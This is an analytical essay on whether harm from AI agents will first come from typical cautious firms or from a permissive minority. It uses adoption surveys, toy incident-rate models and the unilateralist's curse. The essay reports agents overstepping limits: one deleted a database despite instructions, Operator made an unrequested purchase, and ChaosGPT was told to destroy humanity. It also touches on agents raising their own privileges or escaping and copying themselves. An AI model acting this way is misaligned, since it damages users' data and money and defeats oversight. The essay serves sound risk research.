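# Do AI agent risks arrive with typical firms or with the most permissive users?

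## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI agents are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text, such as running code, sending messages, changing records and spending money on someone's behalf. Ordinary firms mostly adopt agents slowly and keep a person checking the work, while a minority of startups, hobbyists and early adopters give them broad powers and little supervision. Forecasts of when agents will begin to cause serious harm may therefore be later if they are based on ordinary firms than if they are based on this minority.

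Two invented cases show the gap. A bank pilots an agent in its complaints department with read-only rights, so the agent can read customer correspondence and suggest replies but cannot alter records or send letters. A clerk checks every draft. A three-person startup gives an agent running on the same model its production credentials, the passwords and keys to the live system that paying customers use. The founders have also turned on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without a person confirming each step, because the confirmations held up overnight work. If the model misreads an instruction, the bank gets a bad draft, while the startup may lose its customers' data.

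### Agents and deployers

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. Other recent definitions are narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that the system make plans and work through several steps with uncertain outcomes, all with little to no human oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes low oversight in its definition, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the slightly looser phrase "relatively little human intervention during execution".

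That last requirement is a problem for a question about supervision. If an agent must run with hardly any oversight, the bank's pilot is not an agent, and the definition excludes cautious deployers before anyone has compared them with the rest. Anthropic's broader definition covers both cases, so it suits this question better.

A deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and decides what it may do. The deployer is usually not the developer, who trains the model, and need not be the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a human or another AI. At the bank, the developer, the deployer (the bank itself) and the user (a clerk) are separate. At the startup, the same three people deploy and use the agent, so the people who want the job finished also set the rules. A permissive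 deployer gives agents broad permissions with little supervision. Some writers prefer the term "tail deployer", after the thin end of a statistical distribution. A typical firm is near the middle of that distribution, both in how far it has adopted agents and in how careful it is with them.

Developers also cannot see what some deployers do. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. (An open-source model must also include more, such as the code and the training data, though people disagree about how much more.) *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people who download an open-weight model can use and modify it without restriction. The developer cannot watch what they do with it or take it back. Customers reach a hosted model through the developer's own servers, which gives the developer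 only a limited view of how they use it. For example, Anthropic cannot reliably link a business customer's separate requests into one session of agent work, and it cannot see whether a person later reviews the output.

Agents' capabilities have changed quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The evaluation group METR used a more generous standard, success in half of all attempts, and estimated that one model of that period could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Both figures are out of date, because as of December 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams.

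Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers in early 2026. The sample also included agents that sorted customer service requests, sent meeting reminders, retrieved patients' medical records and placed cryptocurrency trades, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. In a later analysis covering about 235,000 people, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

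### Capability, permission and access

The bank and the startup use models with the same capability, meaning they can perform the same tasks equally well. The two firms differ in the permission they give the agent (what it may do without asking a person) and the access they give it (the data, money, systems and people its actions can reach).

Permission and access are easy to confuse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes them using the example of a social media site. One agent may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish. Another may have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so it cannot use that permission. The report calls what an agent can reach and use its "affordances". Bengio and colleagues also distinguish criticality, which is the importance of the systems that the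 agent touches. The software may not distinguish a test database from a bank's payment ledger, but the ledger is more critical. It is simplest to treat criticality as a property of access, because access to some systems is more dangerous than access to others.

Deployers choose how much to supervise, so greater capability does not by itself reduce supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang make this point by holding an agent's model, tools and surroundings fixed and varying only the role of its user. Their five roles range from operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency stop but has no other influence. The startup's founders have made themselves something close to observers, though nothing about the model required it. Anthropic found that its users as a whole, by contrast,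 let models do less independent work than the models are capable of.

The boundary between permission and access can shift while an agent is running. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives the example of an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and can therefore assign itself computing resources or raise its own privileges. Permission to run any code on a machine has a similar effect, because it covers many actions that the owner never considered individually. Production credentials likewise give an agent more than a single right.

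Roughly speaking, access limits how bad an error can get, and permission determines whether anyone has a chance to catch it first. Greater capability can lower or raise the risk. A better model makes fewer mistakes on a given job, but its owner is likely to trust it with longer jobs and check on it less often.

### Why an average can hide the extremes

Suppose ten deployers let the following shares of their agents' actions go ahead without a person's approval: 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 100 per cent. The mean is 14 per cent and the median, the middle of the ranked values, is 5 per cent. Either figure would suggest a cautious population, and a reader could not tell from them that one of the ten agents runs with no approval at all. The mean would be the same if all ten deployers were at 14 per cent and no such agent existed.

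Growth can make the average even more misleading. Suppose ten more firms start using agents, all at 5 per cent. The mean across the twenty falls to 9.5 per cent, so deployers would appear more careful in a survey, although the firm at 100 per cent has changed nothing. Anthropic saw a related pattern in Claude Code, where the median stretch of uninterrupted work stayed around 45 seconds while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within a few months. The company says the median held steady because new and inexperienced users kept arriving.

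The result also depends on whether one averages over deployers or actions. Suppose each of the nine cautious agents in the original ten carries out 100 actions a day, and the permissive one 1,000. Of the 1,900 actions, 1,040 now go ahead without approval, which is 55 per cent, while the figure for the average deployer is still 14 per cent. Both figures are correct, but either one alone would give a reader a quite different picture. Published figures depend on similar choices. Anthropic sampled its business traffic action by action, which gives more weight to deployments that take many steps. To protect privacy, it also left out groups of activity with too few customers, so the rarest uses do not appear. Anthropic's summary says that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, but that such averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier".

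The average is still useful for harms that depend on totals, since multiplying it by the number of deployers gives the total. But we cannot use it to predict when an event will happen if a single deployer is enough to cause it.

### Three dates for the start of risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Read strictly, this definition means the risk from agents began when somebody first connected one to a system that mattered. But people who ask when risk begins usually want to know when harm arrives, and they may mean any of three dates.

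One is the date of the first notable harm, meaning an event that outsiders hear about and treat as evidence about agents, however large or small the damage. That date has already passed, since *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes how an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code, and how OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

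The first severe harm is harder to date because the date depends on what counts as severe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* takes its threshold from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The deleted database and the unwanted purchase fall below that threshold, in a category the Playbook labels "deviation". But the same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the choice of comparison can change the threshold by a factor of ten or more. Money is also a rough proxy for severity. An agent's error that killed several hospital patients might cost less than either figure, but few people would hesitate to call it severe.

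Of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios collected in the report, only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate, and the lowest estimate was $30 billion. A careless deployer's first severe accident would probably fall between the two real incidents, which are below the threshold, and the costed scenarios, which are far above it. The scenarios offer little guidance on accidents in that range.

The last of the three dates is when sustained, large-scale harm begins. No single event marks it, because the harm consists of events that recur month after month across many organisations, at a rate that insurers or statisticians could measure. Each event may be modest. A thousand accidents a year at $2 million each would all count as deviations on the scale above, but together they would cost $2 billion, more than the threshold for a national-level event.

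The answer may depend on whether "arrive" refers to the first notable harm, sustained harm or the first severe harm. One permissive deployer can be enough to cause the first notable harm. Sustained harm requires a great many deployers, so typical firms play a larger part in it. The first severe harm could come from either group, depending on whether the people who supervise least also have access to the systems where an error would do the most damage.

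### The two positions, and the place of malice

According to the normal-technology view, the dangers of AI come mainly from its real-world use, and organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes would be serious. Serious harm should therefore build gradually, leaving people and institutions time to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that the most aggressive adopters, not the most conservative, set the speed of adoption. If the same is true of harm, the progress of the cautious majority is a poor guide to when harm will start.

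"Aggressive" in that argument does not quite mean "permissive". The adopters that matter most to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are AI laboratories, governments and militaries, which can adopt early and still supervise closely, while a hobbyist may adopt late and supervise nothing. Speed and carelessness often go together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Both may come from a lack of worry about the risks. The companion volume to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks of agents as a leading bottleneck to their adoption, and those risks presumably hold back the deployers who take them seriously but not the others.

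Carelessness also needs separating from malice. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which someone sets out to cause harm, from malfunction, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. The comparison between typical firms and permissive users is mainly about malfunction and the carelessness that allows it. A criminal chooses the model, permissions and target to cause damage, so the timing of a deliberate attack depends on what models can do and who can obtain them, and only a little on how quickly ordinary firms adopt agents.

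Some cases are hard to classify as careless or malicious. Bengio and colleagues, for example, raise the possibility that people who grow attached to an AI system will remove its restrictions on ethical grounds. A more common case is probably a stranger hijacking a careless deployer's agent. Only the attacker means harm, but the attack works through permissions the deployer granted, and tighter permissions would have limited the damage. Because the question is whose habits determine when the risks arrive, such a case counts as carelessness.

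## The argument that agent risks wait for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to bring large changes, but over decades. Although they write about AI in general, a reader can easily conclude from slow adoption that harm from agents will also come late.

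### Four stages, each with a limit on speed

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI technique to its effects on society into invention, product development, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages with programming. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters make simple apps for themselves, and in the adaptation stage software becomes extremely personalised.

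Invention slows down when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as when the field sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Hardware and computing costs also slow invention. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends little on this stage, because they think their forecast would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

At the product stage, the main obstacle is the gap between what a system can do and what it can do reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But that loop took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Also, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to learn it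 one sector, or even one firm, at a time.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called the reliability gap a major barrier to useful agents. That gap has since narrowed a good deal in software. In May 2026, in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for not making clear how much people had intervened or whether the agents had copied existing code, but they still counted the project among mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. For software at least, the argument now depends more on the two later stages.

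Early adoption takes time because people have to change their habits and learn what a tool is bad at. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adaptation is slower still because whole organisations, and sometimes laws, have to change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise factories' productivity. The gains came once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

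These limits do not apply equally to every deployer. The three-person startup with the unsupervised agent has no departments to reorganise and no training programme to write. It can enter the early-adoption stage on the day a product is released, and it may never need the fourth stage.

### What the evidence of slow diffusion covers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are costly. In earlier work they compiled about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, including tools that estimate criminal risk, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most still use regression and other decades-old statistical techniques. More complex machine learning is rare, and they found no transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They attribute the lag largely to safety, because testers find it hard to anticipate every condition in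 which a complex model will have to work.

Their main example is a tool that the health-records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test scores partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

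Both examples are better evidence that adoption is slow than that harm comes late. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that predictive applications have proliferated. An old statistical formula can still lead to a bad decision about a defendant or a child. Hospitals are among the most cautious buyers, yet they started using the sepsis tool before they knew how badly it would perform.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) uses a figure from ChatGPT as evidence of slow adoption among ordinary users. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using one on any given day. Evidently, people can have access to a better tool for months without using it.

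But according to the same guide, use of the thinking models rose dramatically with GPT-5, when OpenAI began choosing the model for users automatically. Users hardly had to change their habits, because the company had changed the default. A developer could loosen the permissions of many customers' agents just as quickly. Even 1 per cent of users can also be a large group, since 1 per cent of a hundred million is a million people.

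### Deployment and diffusion

The argument that risks wait for adoption depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in the guide that benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They think the long chain of events between a new capability and its effects gives people and institutions many chances to intervene.

They also insist that "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment means release, and a company can release a new chatbot capability to hundreds of millions of people almost instantly. Diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, including those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

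These two claims undercut the argument that slow diffusion means late risk. If harm becomes possible once somebody deploys a system, and deployment comes before diffusion, then harm can come before diffusion too. A defender could reply that "deployed" means real use in the claim about risk and only release in the other. This is probably closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor intend, since a product that nobody uses is unlikely to hurt anyone. But a single deployer, even an atypical one, can put a system to real use.

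### How many firms use AI, and how many use agents

Most adoption figures cover AI of any kind, and they vary widely with the question. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in "any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows how much the wording matters. In September 2025 about 12 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes to the old question. By February 2026 about 30 per cent answered yes to the new one. (The bureau has called the technology "Super Intelligence" in its questions since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order. The figures here come from before that change.)

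The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the national rate of overall AI use by firms at 19.8 per cent in early May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, extends the series to October. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the official survey with payment records from Ramp, a company whose platform businesses use to manage their spending. Of the surveys, only the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which covers respondents around the world, measures the use of agents separately from overall AI use.

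| What the figure measures | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI (Census data, from Kent Applied) | A representative sample of US businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6%, 21 September to 4 October 2026 |
| Any AI (Ramp data, from Benaich) | US businesses in Ramp's payment records | A payment for an AI product or service during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
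| Any AI (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, May to June 2026 |
| Agents (Tinkoff and colleagues) | The same respondents | "Scaling" agents in at least one function | 40% at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, 22% at smaller ones, May to June 2026 |

The Census figure is the best guide to American firms as a whole. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp result as more than half of all businesses, but that result covers only businesses in Ramp's records. McKinsey's sample leans towards big companies, with 36 per cent of respondents working at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

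Even in the Census data, the picture of the typical firm depends on whether one counts firms or workers. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the bureau's survey, 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions. Adoption also does not rise steadily with firm size. In the averages that Willison calculated to early October, 23.3 per cent of firms with one to four employees used AI, slightly more than among firms with five to nineteen, compared with 40.7 per cent of the largest firms.

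Firms have also been adopting AI a little faster than they expected. In the six months to May 2026, between 20 and 23 per cent told the U.S. Census Bureau that they expected to use AI within six months. By early October, the share using it was above that range. Firms' earlier forecasts were more accurate, based on what the Federal Reserve (2026) found for the first half of 2025.

The Census figures cannot show how many firms use agents. The bureau's list of examples included "virtual agents", but also machine learning and voice recognition, and a firm answers yes if it uses any of them. Tinkoff and colleagues define agents more narrowly, as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. On that definition, the share of respondents at large organisations who reported scaling agents rose from 27 per cent in 2025 to 40 per cent in 2026.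 At smaller organisations the share hardly changed, and 41 per cent of respondents there reported no use of agents at all. The overall share did not exceed 12 per cent in any single business function.

Agents are spreading unevenly, and fastest in the big companies that one might expect to be most careful. Those companies are not necessarily permissive, because a firm that is scaling agents may require human approval for every consequential action or for none. The flat figure for smaller organisations covers all those with revenue under $1 billion, so it is weak evidence about three-person startups.

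### The reply that aggressive adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the wrong adopters. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire experts to connect it to its systems and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can consult a language model by opening a browser. Predictive tools spread slowly through a process that users of newer AI mostly bypass, often against company policy.

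As evidence, the group cites one study that found 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another that found AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It also cites a survey of government employees in which 51 per cent used AI daily or several times a week, and media reports that officials may have taken the formula for US tariffs from a chatbot, which the government denies. The formula made little economic sense, but popular models had recommended it when asked how to set tariffs.

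These examples show that people adopt AI quickly and informally, but they are weaker evidence of how far people rely on it. The 76 per cent figure for doctors is hard to reconcile with the 12 per cent who sought a second opinion on a diagnosis, and the most likely explanation is that the surveys measured different things. In the typical case that the AI Futures Project describes, a doctor asks a model to check a treatment plan for problems. The doctor still makes the decision, and no agent accesses the patient's record.

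One part of the reply does apply to agents. If employees adopt AI on their own, their firm's survey answers may not describe what happens inside it. An employee at the cautious bank could run an agent on a work laptop while the bank truthfully reports that its official pilot has read-only rights. So some permissive deployers may work inside typical firms, and company averages would miss them.

The group's main thesis, however, concerns AI laboratories, governments and militaries. Laboratories face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can use them for AI research, which would produce better models for the next round of research. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. Such actors are in a position to change the course of events, so their speed matters even if everyone else is slow. A hobbyist who adopts just as fast sets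 off no comparable feedback loop. The reply is a good reason to distrust the average speed of adoption as a guide to risk, but it does not show that careless individuals or startups will cause serious harm.

Steve Newman (2025), in *Lab vs. Life*, comes closer to addressing the permissive deployer. Newman suggests that nimble startups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete cautious organisations. Newman reads the normal-technology forecast as a prediction that AI will follow the pattern of past technologies, combined with a choice not to "throw caution to the winds". But each deployer makes that choice separately, and a cautious majority cannot make it for the rest.

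### A forecast from diffusion, a safety case from control

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the guide that their economic forecast depends on barriers that slow adoption, while their case for safety rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's aims match human intentions. They add that a reader can coherently accept either argument without the other.

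Most of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind come from older branches of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a preset threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of having a person approve every action, because the person tends to approve actions without scrutiny or the firm loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect market forces to give firms much of the incentive to control AI, since they think poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation where that incentive falls short.

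One piece of evidence for this argument is the record of self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did best. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. This is decent evidence that carelessness fails as a long-term strategy, at least where the public can see who is at fault. It is much less reassuring about when accidents will start, because the market and regulators punished these companies for what they had already done. The same discipline would drive a careless deployer out of business sooner without necessarily delaying its first accident.

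Diffusion plays a smaller part in the safety argument. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could act too late if adoption were very rapid, but they say they have seen no such adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. They also argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. They call this a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology.

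That may well be true of the bank. But the startup in the opening example skipped the trial period that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and the product need not have included anything to prevent that.

They briefly consider such a deployer when listing reasons their optimism about accidents might be wrong. They say a control failure by "a relatively inconspicuous deployer" could lead to catastrophe, for example if an agent escaped and copied itself. They treat this as a misalignment risk, the most speculative kind in their account, and answer that stronger cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure would help contain it. But a small deployer's agent can do serious damage without escaping. Suppose the startup hosts appointment records for several hundred clinics and its agent deletes them. The agent acts inside the startup's own systems with valid credentials, so defences that keep intruders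 out would not stop it. If the founders had made a backup that the agent couldn't reach, the records might be recoverable.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguished diffusion from misuse more sharply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but was far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They wrote that their argument about jobs rests on the speed of diffusion, while their argument about misuse rests on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more and on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They noted that an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They expect a rough transition, with real risk to poorly defended systems in schools, hospitals and power grids.

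Attackers can adopt agents early because they have no organisation to retrain or committee to persuade. The same holds for hobbyists and small startups, although Kapoor and Narayanan made the point only about attackers. Careless deployers in these groups could therefore cause harm early, but the harm would not necessarily be severe. Unlike attackers, they do not choose targets. They can damage only what their agents happen to reach, and most of their errors will probably do little harm.

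### The missing premise

According to this argument, serious harm from agents will come late because typical firms adopt agents slowly. That conclusion follows only if we also assume that agents cannot do serious harm until typical firms have adopted them.

The premise is nearly true by definition for sustained harm, which requires a great many deployers. It could also be true of single disasters if permissive deployers lacked access to anything important. A hobbyist's agent might then wipe the hobbyist's own files every week while slower procedures kept hospitals, banks and power companies safe.

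Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest support for the premise is their claim that a system must be shown to work before it is given access to consequential decisions. That claim would have to hold for all or nearly all deployers with dangerous access to delay the first serious harm. Their evidence concerns hospitals, insurers, courts and car makers, which face regulators and lawsuits. It gives much less reason to expect the same restraint from a founder working alone. A survey of average adoption can't settle the question either, because it counts firms and doesn't measure what their agents can access.

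Slow adoption also may not delay serious accidents for long, even if they require access that only large organisations have. Agents are now spreading fastest in those organisations, and individual deployments can reach important systems well before the typical firm has adopted agents throughout its business.

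## How a permissive minority changes the date of the first harm

A small group of permissive deployers can cause an incident long before typical firms would, provided its members have accidents often enough to make up for their small number. A simple model gives the accident rate this requires.

### Adding up incident rates

A deployer's incident rate is the number of harmful events of a stated severity that it can expect in a year. Suppose that each rate stays constant, and that an incident at one deployer makes an incident at another no more or less likely. Then the rate for the whole population is the sum of the individual rates. With two groups of deployers:

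total rate = (permissive deployers × their incident rate) + (cautious firms × their incident rate)

If the total rate is R incidents a year, the chance of no incident in t years is e^(−Rt), and the expected wait for the first incident is 1/R years. The chance that the first incident comes from a particular group equals that group's share of the total rate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 permissive deployers average 0.5 incidents a year each and cautious firms average 0.001 each. The permissive group then causes 50 incidents a year, however many cautious firms there are.

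| Cautious firms | Their incidents per year | Permissive group's share of all incidents | Expected wait with the permissive group | Expected wait without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 98% | 7.2 days | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 10 | 83% | 6.1 days | 37 days |
| 50,000 | 50 | 50% | 3.7 days | 7.3 days |
| 100,000 | 100 | 33% | 2.4 days | 3.7 days |

With 1,000 cautious firms, the permissive group shortens the expected wait for the first incident from a year to a week. With 100,000, it brings the first incident forward by little more than a day, and two thirds of incidents happen at cautious firms. The two groups cause equal numbers of incidents when there are 50,000 cautious firms. A minority can therefore determine when incidents start even if the majority later causes most of them.

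The effect is clearer if cautious firms adopt gradually. Suppose the 100 permissive deployers start on the first day and cautious firms join at a steady 10,000 a year. On their own, the cautious firms would have their first incident after nearly five months on average. Adding the permissive group would shorten the expected wait to about a week. The cautious firms would need five years to match the permissive group's yearly number of incidents and ten years to match its cumulative total.

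A forecaster who knew only the typical firm would apply the cautious rate to all 10,100 deployers in the table's second row and get an expected wait of 36 days, which is six times too long. The mean incident rate, about 0.006, would give the right answer because it includes the permissive deployers' accidents. But a forecaster can't calculate that mean from adoption surveys, which don't measure incident rates.

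Each level of severity needs its own calculation. Suppose one in 1,000 of the permissive group's incidents is severe, because most of its agents have little access to anything important, compared with one in 50 at cautious firms. With 10,000 cautious firms, the permissive group would cause 0.05 severe incidents a year and the cautious firms 0.2. The expected wait for a severe incident would be four years with the permissive group and five without it. The permissive group would cause five in six of all incidents but only one in five of the severe ones, so its effect on the date of the first severe incident depends heavily on how much dangerous access its agents have.

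### How large the difference in rates has to be

The permissive group causes most incidents if the ratio of its incident rate to the cautious group's is larger than the ratio of cautious deployers to permissive ones. In the example, the permissive rate is 500 times the cautious one. The real ratio is unknown. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, assumes the size of losses because insurers do not yet have systematic claim histories for agents.

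One experiment gives some idea of how much a deployer's care matters when the model stays the same. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, whose agent had to email quarterly updates to clients. In each run, a manager sent six increasingly insistent messages pressing the agent to reach more people. In 15 runs, the agent's instructions defined eligible recipients as existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In another 15, the instructions said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of the runs with full instructions and 13 of those with vague ones. In the worst run, it emailed 220 people, although only 14 were eligible.

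That is a ratio of about three, far below 500. At that ratio, 100 permissive deployers would cause about a quarter of all incidents alongside 1,000 cautious firms, and the two groups would cause equal numbers of incidents at 325 cautious firms instead of 50,000.

The true ratio could be much larger, because the comparison varied only the wording of the instructions. In every run the agent could send email without a person's approval, so even the runs with full instructions had weaker safeguards than the bank whose clerk checks every draft. When Voroshilov added other controls, such as a search tool that could not retrieve ineligible contacts, the unlawful emails stopped. An unsupervised agent may also complete many more tasks in a year, which would raise its owner's yearly rate even if the risk per task were the same. With one main model, one task and 15 runs per version, the experiment is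 too small to establish the ratio, but it shows that a deployer can change the incident rate without changing the model.

### Why somebody will be at the extreme

The example so far assumes that permissive deployers exist. When many people decide separately how much freedom to give their agents, at least one will probably give far more than average.

Suppose permissiveness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with about two thirds of values within one standard deviation of the mean. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 10 independent draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5 above it. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.2 for 1,000 draws.

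The maximum grows slowly with the number of deployers, reaching just under five standard deviations for a million. But a modest difference in permissiveness could mean a large difference in risk. If each standard deviation multiplied the incident rate by ten (another invented number), the most permissive of 1,000 deployers would typically have more than 1,500 times the rate of one at the mean.

The normal distribution probably understates how permissive the most permissive deployer is, because a setting such as auto-approve is either on or off. In the earlier example of ten deployers, the one whose agent needed no approval was about three standard deviations above the mean, twice what we would expect from a normal distribution.

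Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse a related problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse. Several people or institutions can each take an action that affects everyone. In one of their examples, any of 20 countries could cool the planet by releasing aerosols into the atmosphere. Each country wants what is best for everyone, but estimates the action's value with some error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. A harmful action will happen if even one country overestimates its value badly enough, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, not the average.

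In their model, V is the true value of the action and F(x) is the probability that an actor's error in estimating V is no larger than x. A single actor refrains from a harmful action with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. If the errors are normally distributed and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a lone actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance rises to about 50 per cent with four actors and 82 per cent with ten. In 1859, for example, the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, as many others could have done. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

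The model assumes that errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. It also assumes that everyone has the same goal, that the action is worth the same whoever takes it, and that nobody can stop anybody else. Agent deployers do not meet all of these assumptions. A startup that turns on auto-approve gets its work done overnight while its customers bear part of the risk, so it may go ahead even if it estimates the total risk correctly. This makes an extreme decision more likely than in the model. Shared advice can make an extreme decision less likely, because a thousand deployers who follow the same guide are not deciding independently, but if the guide is bad, they will all be permissive at once. A deployer's bad decision adds that deployer's incident rate to the total but does not guarantee harm.

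Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone, but they concede that much of what we now consider progress came from mavericks who ignored their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue against the recommendation. But whether unilateral action is good on balance is a separate question from who acts first. A permissive startup could both discover a valuable use for agents and have the first serious accident.

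A better reason to doubt that the most optimistic person decides the outcome is that institutions often catch individual mistakes, as Armstrong argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). A researcher can safely send a doubtful drug candidate to later trials because they are designed to find its side effects. A bank has similar checks, though a three-person startup may have none. Armstrong thinks the curse still matters for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and cites future AI as an example of all three. He thinks smaller companies have less need to worry about it because regulators are more likely to be able to deal with their products afterwards. Such action could limit the total damage, but it would come too late to prevent the first accident.

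### Why capability and access also matter

In April 2023 somebody told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It ran on AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model break a goal into steps and work through them. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to Destroy Humanity* reports that the user chose a "continuous" mode, which let the agent run until it had accomplished its task. The agent searched Google for destructive weapons and posted a tweet about a Soviet nuclear bomb. It could do no worse because, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, it lacked "both the intelligence and the means". Whether or not the user was joking, they gave an agent extreme freedom well before agents could do much with it.

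A serious accident requires a model capable of the harmful action, a deployer who lets it act unchecked, and access to something important. A single deployment must combine all three, so the earliest possible date is when the last of them becomes available. If permissive deployers always exist, that date depends only on capability and access.

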